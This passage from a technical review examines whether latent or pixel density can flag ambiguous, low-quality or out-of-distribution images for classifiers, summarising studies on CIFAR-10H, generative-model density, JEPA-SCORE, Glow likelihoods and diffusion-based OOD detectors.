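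Raters can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that an image is clear either. Beyer and colleagues report that their raters often got closely related animals wrong, so for animals, the researchers counted the original label as an extra vote in the final labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. They confirmed which snake it was by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

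Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from AI models. They found that a third of the photographs have more than one correct label, compared with 14.9% in ImageNet-ReaL. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the photographs contained nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes. The annotators at first labelled every object they could find, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues told them to label only objects that stand out immediately. The number of photographs counted as ambiguous therefore depends partly on the instructions.

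CIFAR-10H avoids some of these problems because people labelled every test image and the pictures usually show one object. But with so many raters, one careless click can break unanimity. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that the raters disagreed on 64% of the images, but the average entropy was only 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image would score 0.072 if 49 of its 51 raters chose one class and the other two both chose another.

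Forcing each person to pick one class also hides that person's doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues let raters mark several digits as possible, and they caution that an agreement statistic that leaves out these multiple-digit answers understates the disagreement on the hardest images.

### Later tests and newer encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of latent density with annotator disagreement on a newer network. Two later studies tested other scores on older kinds of network and also found limited agreement. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) reported linear correlations of at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on noisy ImageNet photographs. Training a classifier on the full distribution of human votes raised its correlation from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on the ImageNet photographs, so some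 of the gap between people and classifiers comes from training on one label per image.

Singh and Pakrashi compared eight classifiers with the CIFAR-10H raters. All eight picked the same class for 78% of the images that divided people, so even a vote among the classifiers would miss most of those images. Correlations for single classifiers ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+, a set of faces that people labelled by emotion.

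*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two scores on the same faces. Annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.657 with the aleatoric score and 0.586 with the epistemic score, which was high for OOD images. So a score that detects unfamiliar images can also track ambiguity, although the Mahalanobis score did not on ImageNet.

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the closest result for density in a newer latent space. The method uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and measures how typical an image's features are of its predicted class. In a random sample of ImageNet photographs, most of those with high uncertainty were ambiguous or mislabelled, including a Siamese cat and a picture mislabelled in a mix-up between a cowboy boot and a cowboy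 hat. An unusual wooden spoon also had high uncertainty, although CLIP classified it correctly.

These are individual examples, with no measured correlation with human votes. A plausible reason they differ from the Mahalanobis result is that the two methods select the class differently. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to the nearest class, so a photograph that fits two classes can look typical of one of them. CLIP chooses a class by comparing the photograph with text, and that class may not be the one whose pictures are nearest. Low density under the predicted class can then indicate that another class fits better.

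## Does low density mean poor image quality?

In the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, one density score was the best at detecting mildly damaged photographs and another was the worst. Research on image generators gives clearer but seemingly conflicting results. Pictures from sparse parts of a generator's latent space are often blurred or distorted, but models that estimate density over pixels usually give a blurred photograph a higher density than the sharp original.

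### Latent density of generated images

An image generator turns a latent code, a list of numbers, into a picture. Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, tried to predict the picture's quality from the code alone. For each generator, they collected 60,000 latent codes to represent the training data and scored each new code with a kernel density estimate, usually with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 20. At that width, a collected code 20 units from the new code has 61% of the weight of one at the same point, and a collected code 60 units away has 1%. They expected low-scoring codes to produce poor pictures because a generator is trained on few examples in sparse regions.

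The researchers tested variational autoencoders, latent diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A latent diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to arrive at a code, which a decoder turns into a picture. In a GAN, a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They scored 20,000 random codes per model and looked at pictures from the highest- and lowest-scoring codes. High-scoring faces had clear eyes and hair, while low-scoring faces had blur, artefacts or distorted features. Pictures of digits, clothes, dogs, bedrooms and churches showed much the same pattern.

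Xu and colleagues call the correlation between density and quality high but give no coefficient. They report that the realism score, an existing quality measure, averaged 1.065 for the 200 densest pictures and 1.053 for the densest 1,000. It is hard to say whether that difference is large. The realism score also depends on how close a generated picture lies to real ones in another network's feature space, so the agreement may only mean that the two spaces are sparse in similar places.

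Two other tests are closer to what a user would care about. When a classifier had to learn new classes from a few generated pictures, choosing the densest codes instead of random ones improved accuracy by up to 3.28%. In a small user study, 11 of 12 people found nine high-scoring pictures more realistic than nine low-scoring ones. That agreement is unlikely to be luck, but everyone seems to have judged the same 18 pictures.

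Microscope images of breast tissue were an exception. The low-density ones were mostly blank, and Xu and colleagues saw no loss of quality in them. Their explanation is that blank images are rare in the training set but easy to generate. Low density therefore indicates that an image is rare, and quality suffers only if the image is also hard to generate. A density filter will also discard good pictures of rare animals or uncommon medical conditions. The researchers suggest reducing this problem with a smaller σ, which makes the score depend more on a code's immediate surroundings than on the largest clusters.

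A generator may produce poor images from latent codes in low-density regions. The same reasoning doesn't apply to photographs, because a shaky camera blurs common and rare subjects alike.

### Density over pixels and over codes

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, compared the density of a GAN-generated picture over pixels with the density of the code that produced it. Because a GAN has no encoder to find the code of a real photograph, they trained further networks on generated pictures to predict each density directly from an image. They then used these networks to rank real images.

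| Real images | Density over pixels | Density over codes |
|---|---|---|
| Densest CIFAR-10 photographs | Small objects on plain, often blue backgrounds | Large, well-defined objects |
| Least dense CIFAR-10 photographs | Complex backgrounds and fine detail | Unusual arrangements or backgrounds, such as a car with its bonnet open or an aeroplane in a green sky |
| Densest MNIST digits | Only 1s | A mixture of digits |

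Images of the digit 1 had the highest density over pixels even when the GAN was trained without any 1s. Krusinga and colleagues suggest this is because most pixels of a 1 are black, the most common value, which puts it close to many other digits.

Density over codes matches what people mean by a good picture more closely than density over pixels does, at least among the highest-ranked images. Among the lowest-ranked, an open bonnet and a green sky are unusual content rather than image faults. These observations come from inspecting the extremes, without a numerical measure of quality. The two densities partly agree. Among 50,000 generated pictures, those with the lowest density over pixels were badly malformed.

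### Change of variables

To see how the two densities are related, take a picture that consists of a single number x, and an encoder f that turns it into a code z = f(x). Assume that f is smooth and invertible. A random picture falls between x and x + dx with probability p_X(x) dx. The encoder maps this short interval to one of length |f′(x)| dx, which has probability p_Z(z) |f′(x)| dx. Both intervals contain the same pictures, so the probabilities must be equal:

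p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

For a real picture with thousands of pixel values, the Jacobian J(x) replaces the derivative. This matrix records how much each number in the code changes when each pixel value changes. The absolute value of its determinant tells us how much the encoder expands a small volume around x. Taking logarithms gives

log p_X(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Density over pixels combines latent density with a stretching term. If two pictures have equally dense codes but the encoder stretches space more around one of them, that one has the higher density over pixels. Krusinga and colleagues deliberately left the stretching term out of their density over codes.

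The same formula shows that changing the scale can reverse which of two pictures is denser. Let y be the amount of light in a picture, measured so that the average is 1, and suppose its density is e^(−y). Image files store brightness on a curved scale, which z = √y approximates. The density of z is 2z·e^(−z²). Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) use this pair of densities in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* to warn physicists about searching for rare particle collisions by low density.

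| Picture | Light y | Density over y | Stored brightness z | Density over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.1 | 0.198 |
| Average | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.736 |

The density at the dark picture is 2.7 times the density at the average picture when we measure light, but only about a quarter of it when we measure stored brightness. Taking the square root stretches the scale fivefold at y = 0.01 and halves it at y = 1, which spreads out the dark pictures and packs the average ones closer together. A flag for low density could therefore pick out the average picture on the light scale and the dark picture on the stored scale, although the collection of pictures is the same.

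A linear rescaling multiplies all densities by the same factor and so preserves their order, as Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore does not change the ranking. But neural networks are highly non-linear, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible map can give the points almost any density ranking. This holds even if the density estimate is perfect, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

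A ratio of two densities at the same point doesn't change when the latent space is stretched, because the stretching factor cancels. The posterior probability of a class and the ambiguity score of Li and colleagues are both such ratios, but their atypicality score is not. The choice of latent space for a density flag therefore helps determine which images count as rare.

### JEPA-SCORE

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) estimates density from the stretching term alone, using joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are networks that learn from pictures without class labels. A JEPA takes two altered versions of a picture, for example with different parts hidden, and learns to predict the features of one from the features of the other. The training objective also spreads the features out, because otherwise the network could make this prediction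 trivial by mapping every picture to the same point.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a successfully trained JEPA, the features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.
2. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points from such a Gaussian lie close to the surface of a sphere. With 1,000 features, their distance from the centre typically varies by only about 2%.
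3. The points cover this surface evenly, so the latent density is nearly the same for every picture.
4. Only the stretching term is left to account for differences in density between pictures.

The result is

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σₖ(J(x)), summed over the nonzero singular values σₖ

The singular values are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the image along perpendicular directions. Their product replaces the determinant, which is undefined when the encoder has fewer features than the image has pixel values.

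JEPA-SCORE is thus an estimate of density over pictures, even though it comes from an encoder. Counting the training images near a picture in the same encoder's feature space could give a different ranking. JEPA-SCORE also takes a lot of computation, because the Jacobian of a large encoder is enormous. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) approximates the score with about ten of the Jacobian's largest singular values and uses it to steer an image generator towards rare subjects.

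The theory assumes that training has reached its optimum. On artificial data with a known density, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. For photographs, whose true density is unknown, Balestriero and colleagues mostly show examples. In bird classes, images of birds in flight scored highest and those of seated birds lowest. Flying birds often have only sky behind them, so the score may reflect the plain background.

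### The preference for simple images

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that several kinds of model assign higher density to simpler images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by estimated density and compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity, how small the photograph's JPEG file is and how little neighbouring pixels differ. A positive correlation in the table means that simpler photographs had higher density.

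| Model | How it estimates density | Rank correlation with JPEG simplicity | Rank correlation with pixel smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | Stretching by the encoder | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion model | Gradual removal of noise | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| PixelCNN++ | Predicting each pixel from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| iGPT | Predicting each pixel from earlier ones | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Photographs with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas ranked first, and busy, textured ones ranked last. The models also gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++.

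One possible explanation is that CIFAR-10 contains many plain photographs. To test this, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and then on only the single lowest-density image, which was the same complicated image for all three. The table shows how well the new rankings of the test photographs matched those of the fully trained model. Where there are two figures, they come from different points in training.

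| Model | Before any training | Trained on the lowest 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |

After training on a single complicated photograph, iGPT and Glow still gave plain photographs the highest density, so their estimates can't measure how many similar images the training set contains. Glow had some of this bias before training, but iGPT had almost none. PixelCNN++, when trained on one image, instead gave higher density to photographs with similar colours and textures. This is closer to what a density flag should do, though Lu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting.

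DINOv2, a JEPA-type network, was the exception on CIFAR-10. Its ranking had almost no correlation with those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) or iGPT (−0.02). Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the tiny photographs to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 expects. On full-size ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 agreed with the other models and also favoured simple pictures, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.66 for the three models tested.

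Park and Um suggest another explanation for DINOv2's low scores, which is that the subjects may be rare among the web photographs it learned from. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with its lowest JEPA-SCOREs, 15 were birds and six were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. A preference for simple pictures also doesn't fully explain the results in the original JEPA-SCORE paper, where plain MNIST digits scored lower than ImageNet photographs, especially for networks with larger training sets.

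### How both results can hold

Glow is an invertible encoder, so the change-of-variables formula splits its density exactly into two terms, latent density and a stretching term. When Lu and colleagues computed both for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ranking by full density had a correlation of 0.9975 with the stretching term and only 0.588 with latent density. Plain pictures therefore rank high in Glow almost entirely because of the stretching term, which Xu and colleagues never compute. A good, detailed picture can have a low density over pixels even when its code lies in a dense part of latent space.

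Xu and colleagues selected generated images by density over latent codes and got better images. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports selecting by density over pixels instead, keeping the 10,000 highest-scoring of 12,000 generated images. This strongly favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, which were not necessarily good.

The usual density flag for a classifier also leaves out the stretching term, so it should be less prone to favouring plain pictures. This is an inference, however, and some of the bias may remain. Even in Glow, latent density and the stretching term had a correlation of 0.537, so both tended to be high for the same photographs.

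### Blurred, noisy and underexposed photographs

If density over pixels rises with simplicity, blurring an image should raise its density, because blur removes detail. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg did in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024). They blurred 192 photographs of faces to six degrees and measured their density under a diffusion model. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. When they steered diffusion models towards the highest-density images they could find, the models produced blurred images and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons.

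Data compression helps explain this. An ideal compression program uses −log₂ p bits for a picture with probability p, so probable pictures have small files. A blurred photograph has a small file because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Karczewski and colleagues found a 97% correlation between density and PNG file size, with smaller files having higher density. However, most of the pictures were blurred copies, so the correlation among sharp photographs alone may well be lower.

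Noise lowers density because it makes pixels unpredictable. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that noise lowered the density of the damaged photographs in CIFAR-10-C, while blur, fog and JPEG compression raised it even as classification accuracy fell. Very little noise is enough. Glow had ranked pictures of house numbers above photographs like those it was trained on, but the pictures fell below those photographs when Lu and colleagues added noise to them. Their paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the reported change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 grey levels.

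None of these studies tested underexposed photographs, so their effect on density can only be inferred. Darkening a picture shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as lowering contrast does, and this should raise its density in pixel space. But photographs taken in poor light also tend to be grainy, particularly if they are brightened afterwards, and grain should lower density. A low-density flag would then catch grainy dark pictures but miss smooth ones. In a classifier's latent space, the result would also depend on how many dark pictures the training set contains.

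### A detector built for image faults

*Low-Quality Image Detection by Hierarchical VAE* (Nanaumi, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) describes a detector for image faults, intended for uses such as checking passport photographs. The detector is trained only on good images. It uses a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has many layers of latent variables (66 in the version for faces). The upper layers hold the overall structure, such as the direction of the face and the colour of the hair, and the lower layers hold fine detail.

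The detector works in four steps:

1. Encode the picture and keep only the latent variables of the upper layers.
2. Fill in the lower layers at random and decode the result. A clean photograph gives a plausible face with a similar structure, but a damaged one often gives a badly distorted face.
3. Encode this new picture as well.
4. Compare the upper-layer distributions of the two pictures, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A large difference indicates a fault.

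This score tests whether the model can redraw the picture from its main features, rather than measuring the density around the picture in latent space. The distorted face also helps a person checking the results, because slight noise or blur is hard to see in a thumbnail.

Nanaumi and colleagues tested 19 kinds of damage to face photographs, all at the mildest level. The table compares three scores by AUROC. Pixel density is the autoencoder's own estimate, and a low value suggests damage. PANDA, a general anomaly detector, adapts a pretrained network to the good pictures and measures how far a new picture is from its nearest neighbours among them. This makes it a form of latent density.

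| Damage | Pixel density | PANDA | Hierarchical VAE detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Defocus blur | 0.001 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.017 | 0.631 | 1.000 |
| Fog | 0.033 | 0.763 | 0.999 |
| Contrast | 0.026 | 0.703 | 0.998 |
| JPEG compression | 0.564 | 0.860 | 0.974 |
| Brightness | 0.649 | 0.525 | 0.466 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.495 | 0.795 | 0.913 |

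Pixel density detected noise perfectly, but it almost always ranked blurred photographs as more typical than undamaged ones. PANDA tended to rank damaged photographs as less typical for every kind of damage, including blur. PANDA's result supports the link between low latent density and poor quality for real photographs, but its AUROC for Gaussian blur was only 0.631, so a flag based on it would miss many blurred faces or raise many false alarms.

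Given the pixel density figures, a simple fix is to flag photographs with unusually high density as well as unusually low density. Le Lan and Dinh describe one such method, the typicality test, which treats a picture as normal only if its log density is close to the average. On these faces it should catch both noise and defocus blur. It would probably work less well on a varied collection, where a sharp photograph of an empty sky can be as plain as a blurred one of a street. Le Lan and Dinh also show that the test's results, like those of an ordinary density flag, depend on the coordinates.

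Part of the hierarchical detector's success comes from a simple measurement of fine detail. The detector keeps 30 upper layers if the picture has a lot of it, as noisy pictures do, and 12 otherwise. When it kept 12 layers for every picture, the AUROC for all kinds of damage together was 0.809 instead of 0.900. Nanaumi and colleagues do not explain how they chose the cut-off between the two settings.

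The detector also did worse on more varied pictures. On small ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.799 for PANDA and 0.668 for pixel density. Faces share roughly the same layout, which probably makes a failed reconstruction easier to recognise.

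## Density flags as detectors of unseen classes

A blurred photograph usually still shows something the classifier has a label for, but when a photograph shows something outside the classifier's list, every possible label is wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that low latent density is unreliable in principle as a warning of such images. A density flag measures whether an image's features are far from the training features, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one label. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source, so a photograph of an unseen class can pass both tests.

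### Dogs among the cats

Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on only three classes of CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. The feature vectors it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

This is feature collapse. The network can probably tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by their fur, or by their lack of wheels and wings, which dogs share. Learning the shape of the muzzle would help it tell dogs from cats but would hardly reduce the training loss. Li, Lu and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-18, so their example does not show whether DDU's spectral normalisation would have separated the dogs from the cats.

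Softmax confidence can fail in the same way. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

### An oracle for ImageNet

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers tested four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs). The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand), Textures (close-ups of patterns and surfaces) and iNaturalist (wildlife). For each combination of classifier and OOD source, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from OOD feature vectors using labelled examples of both, which a density flag never has.

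Li, Lu and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC on new images as the ceiling for any method based on the same features. If the oracle scores 0.90, they call the remaining 0.10 irreducible error. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Irreducible error fell only slowly as networks got larger, and with the largest version of DINOv2 it was still over 0.05 on ImageNet-OOD.

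The oracle is only an approximate ceiling. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary, so it would fail if the OOD images surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, where Mahalanobis distance would work perfectly. The oracle can also score well without being useful. Suppose the dogs landed exactly on top of the cats, and the three familiar classes were equally common. The oracle would learn to flag everything that looks like a cat. It would rank dogs above all aeroplanes and trucks and tie them with cats, for an AUROC of 0.83, yet it could not tell dogs from cats. Mahalanobis distance would score about 0.5 if the three classes were equally spread out, because cats would generally score no higher than aeroplanes or trucks.

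### Why the relevant features are hard to choose

Mahalanobis distance scored well below the oracle even where the features contained useful differences. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features. To test this, they pooled the familiar and OOD feature vectors, found the directions in which the vectors varied most, and measured the distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

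A simple example shows how irrelevant features make OOD images harder to detect. Suppose the features of familiar images are independent Gaussians with unit variance, and OOD images differ only in that the mean of one feature is higher by 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums every feature's squared deviation from its mean for familiar images. The shift therefore adds 9 on average to the squared distance of an OOD image, while the other features add only noise.

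| Number of features | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of an ideal oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Keeping only the shifted feature would solve the problem, but the familiar images look the same in every direction, so we can't tell from them which feature to keep. A detector that kept only the first shifted feature will score 0.5 if the next batch of OOD images differs in another feature.

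Similarly, on ImageNet with a small ViT, the 32 directions found using ImageNet-OOD raised the AUROC on that set but lowered it on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only the training images. On ImageNet-OOD with the ViTs, they performed little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance.

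Training the classifier with an extra "something else" class has the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap on scanned documents and text. In 19 tests, a linear classifier with access to labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. But the gap can be small. With memos as the unseen class, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937, which is good enough for many uses, compared with 0.985 for the linear classifier.

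A mistake in building the test can also make a detector look worse than it is. In Balachandran's first version of the memo test, the training data for both the network and the detector included memos, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

### Familiar photographs that look uncertain

Confidence scores can also be low for familiar images that are ambiguous. Li, Lu and colleagues used the ReaL labels to find ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label. The classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs, and their confidence scores separated the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A low-confidence flag would therefore reject many ambiguous photographs, such as one of a desk with a monitor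 and a keyboard, along with images of unseen classes.

The reverse mistake is also common. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, confidence scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and the three OOD sets, a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. The two scores have partly different weaknesses, but both fail when an OOD image has the same features as a familiar one, because the class scores used to compute softmax confidence also come from those features.

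Measures of epistemic uncertainty can also fail to detect unseen classes. As a Bayesian classifier gets more training data from familiar classes, the uncertainty over its weights shrinks, and so does the uncertainty that should flag OOD images. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

### Likelihood and house numbers

A detector can avoid the classifier by modeling the images themselves and flagging those with low likelihood, meaning low density under the model. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed how badly this method could fail on pixels. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared its likelihoods for new photographs and for SVHN house numbers. Their results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂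 p divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Images from another data set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A difference of 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values adds up to about 3,300 bits. Glow therefore assigned a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN also assigned higher density to the house numbers.

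The failure was one-sided, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the problem partly to the variance of the data. Suppose a Gaussian model has learned that every pixel value varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, and new pictures, also Gaussian, have the same means but half the standard deviation. Nearly all the new pictures will lie closer to the peak than the training pictures do, and so have higher density. A model trained on the less varied pictures would give the more varied ones low density. This is consistent with later studies, which found that such models give simple images higher density.

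In Glow, the latent density of the house numbers was slightly lower than that of the photographs, as it should be, but the stretching term outweighed this difference and gave the house numbers the higher overall density. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same failure in a version of Glow that stretches all images equally, so that term was not the only cause.

### A perfect density can still give the wrong ranking

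Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better density model would not remove the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD are

p(OOD | x) / p(familiar | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)] · [p(OOD) / p(familiar)]

A density model estimates only p(x | familiar). Without p(x | OOD), the ratio could be anything.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar and OOD data follow unit-variance Gaussians centred at 0 and 2, respectively. A model with the correct centre flags points far from 0 in either direction, with an AUROC of 0.855. Moving its centre far to the left makes the model flag the points furthest to the right and raises the AUROC to 0.921. This model fits the familiar data extremely badly but is the best detector in this example, although choosing to move the centre left requires knowing where the OOD data are.

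The level of detail a model tracks also matters. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed gives a dog a hundredth of a cat's likelihood, so a density flag would pick out dogs first, even if the aim is to find animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

The conflict also appeared in real features. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class, with shared covariance, to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. As they moved the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the model described familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. Balachandran's explanation would fit this result. The useful differences may lie in directions where familiar features vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

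### Diffusion models over features

Two other papers from 2025 defend likelihood. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues) and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull) both argue that likelihood's problems come from computing it on pixels, and that it works better in latent space. Both arguments answer Li, Lu and colleagues, although neither paper mentions them.

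Both use diffusion models, which can learn far more complicated shapes than a Gaussian. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the feature vectors of the training images with an existing network.
2. Add varying amounts of random noise to these vectors, and train a second, small network to remove it.
3. For a new image, use the second network to move its feature vector z along a smooth path to a point z_T in a space where familiar images should follow a simple Gaussian.
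4. Add up how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. This gives the density of z:

log p(z) = log p_T(z_T) + total log stretching along the path

This is the change-of-variables formula again, in continuous form.

Ding and colleagues first repeated the SVHN test. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, but one trained on a ResNet-18's features of those photographs gave house numbers lower density. They then ran tests on ImageNet with four sets of OOD images: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The table shows the average AUROC for several networks. "Density given the class" uses the density of the class that the classifier predicts.

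| Network | Diffusion density | Density given the class | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Swin (another transformer) | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| BiT (convolutional) | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | – | 0.931 | – |

Diffusion density clearly beat nearest neighbours only on the ViT, where its class-based version was barely ahead of Mahalanobis distance. On the two convolutional networks, diffusion density did worse than the other two methods. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' larger number of features may need a bigger diffusion model.

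The ViT had also trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many classes outside the usual thousand. Li, Lu and colleagues found that networks with this training were much better at OOD detection, because ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection. Some of the "unseen" classes in Ding and colleagues' tests may therefore have been in the ViT's training data.

### Scores on OpenOOD

Järve and colleagues used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that supplies trained classifiers, fixed data sets and results for many detectors. It divides OOD images into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones, such as textures or digits. They took OpenOOD's ResNet-18 classifiers and trained a diffusion model on the 512 features of each. They tested three scores:

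- exact likelihood, the full density from the formula above
- prior likelihood, which leaves out the stretching term
- TKDL, which measures how well the diffusion model removes noise when told to assume each of the classifier's top five classes in turn, and then applies softmax to the results

The baselines are six of OpenOOD's strongest detectors that use the same classifier. The "best of six" row shows their highest AUROC in each column, which comes from a different detector each time.

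| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.939 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Prior likelihood | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
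| TKDL | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| One simple Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihoods performed nearly as well as the best detectors. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, exact likelihood performed near chance on near-OOD images, and a single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained. This is plausible because Ding and colleagues had good results with a thousand classes, though they used stronger features.

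TKDL was the most consistent of the three, but it is a kind of confidence score rather than a density, because it measures whether one class explains the image much better than the others do. The criticism about ambiguous photographs should therefore apply to it too.

The two groups also looked at whether a better density model is a better detector. With DINOv2 features, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models that assigned higher likelihood to familiar images detected OOD images better, the opposite of what Li, Lu and colleagues saw with Gaussians. In Järve and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model beat simpler estimators on the CIFAR sets but did worse than the Gaussian on ImageNet-200. Improving a badly fitted density model probably helps detection at first, but further improvements may not.

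### When low density is the best possible score

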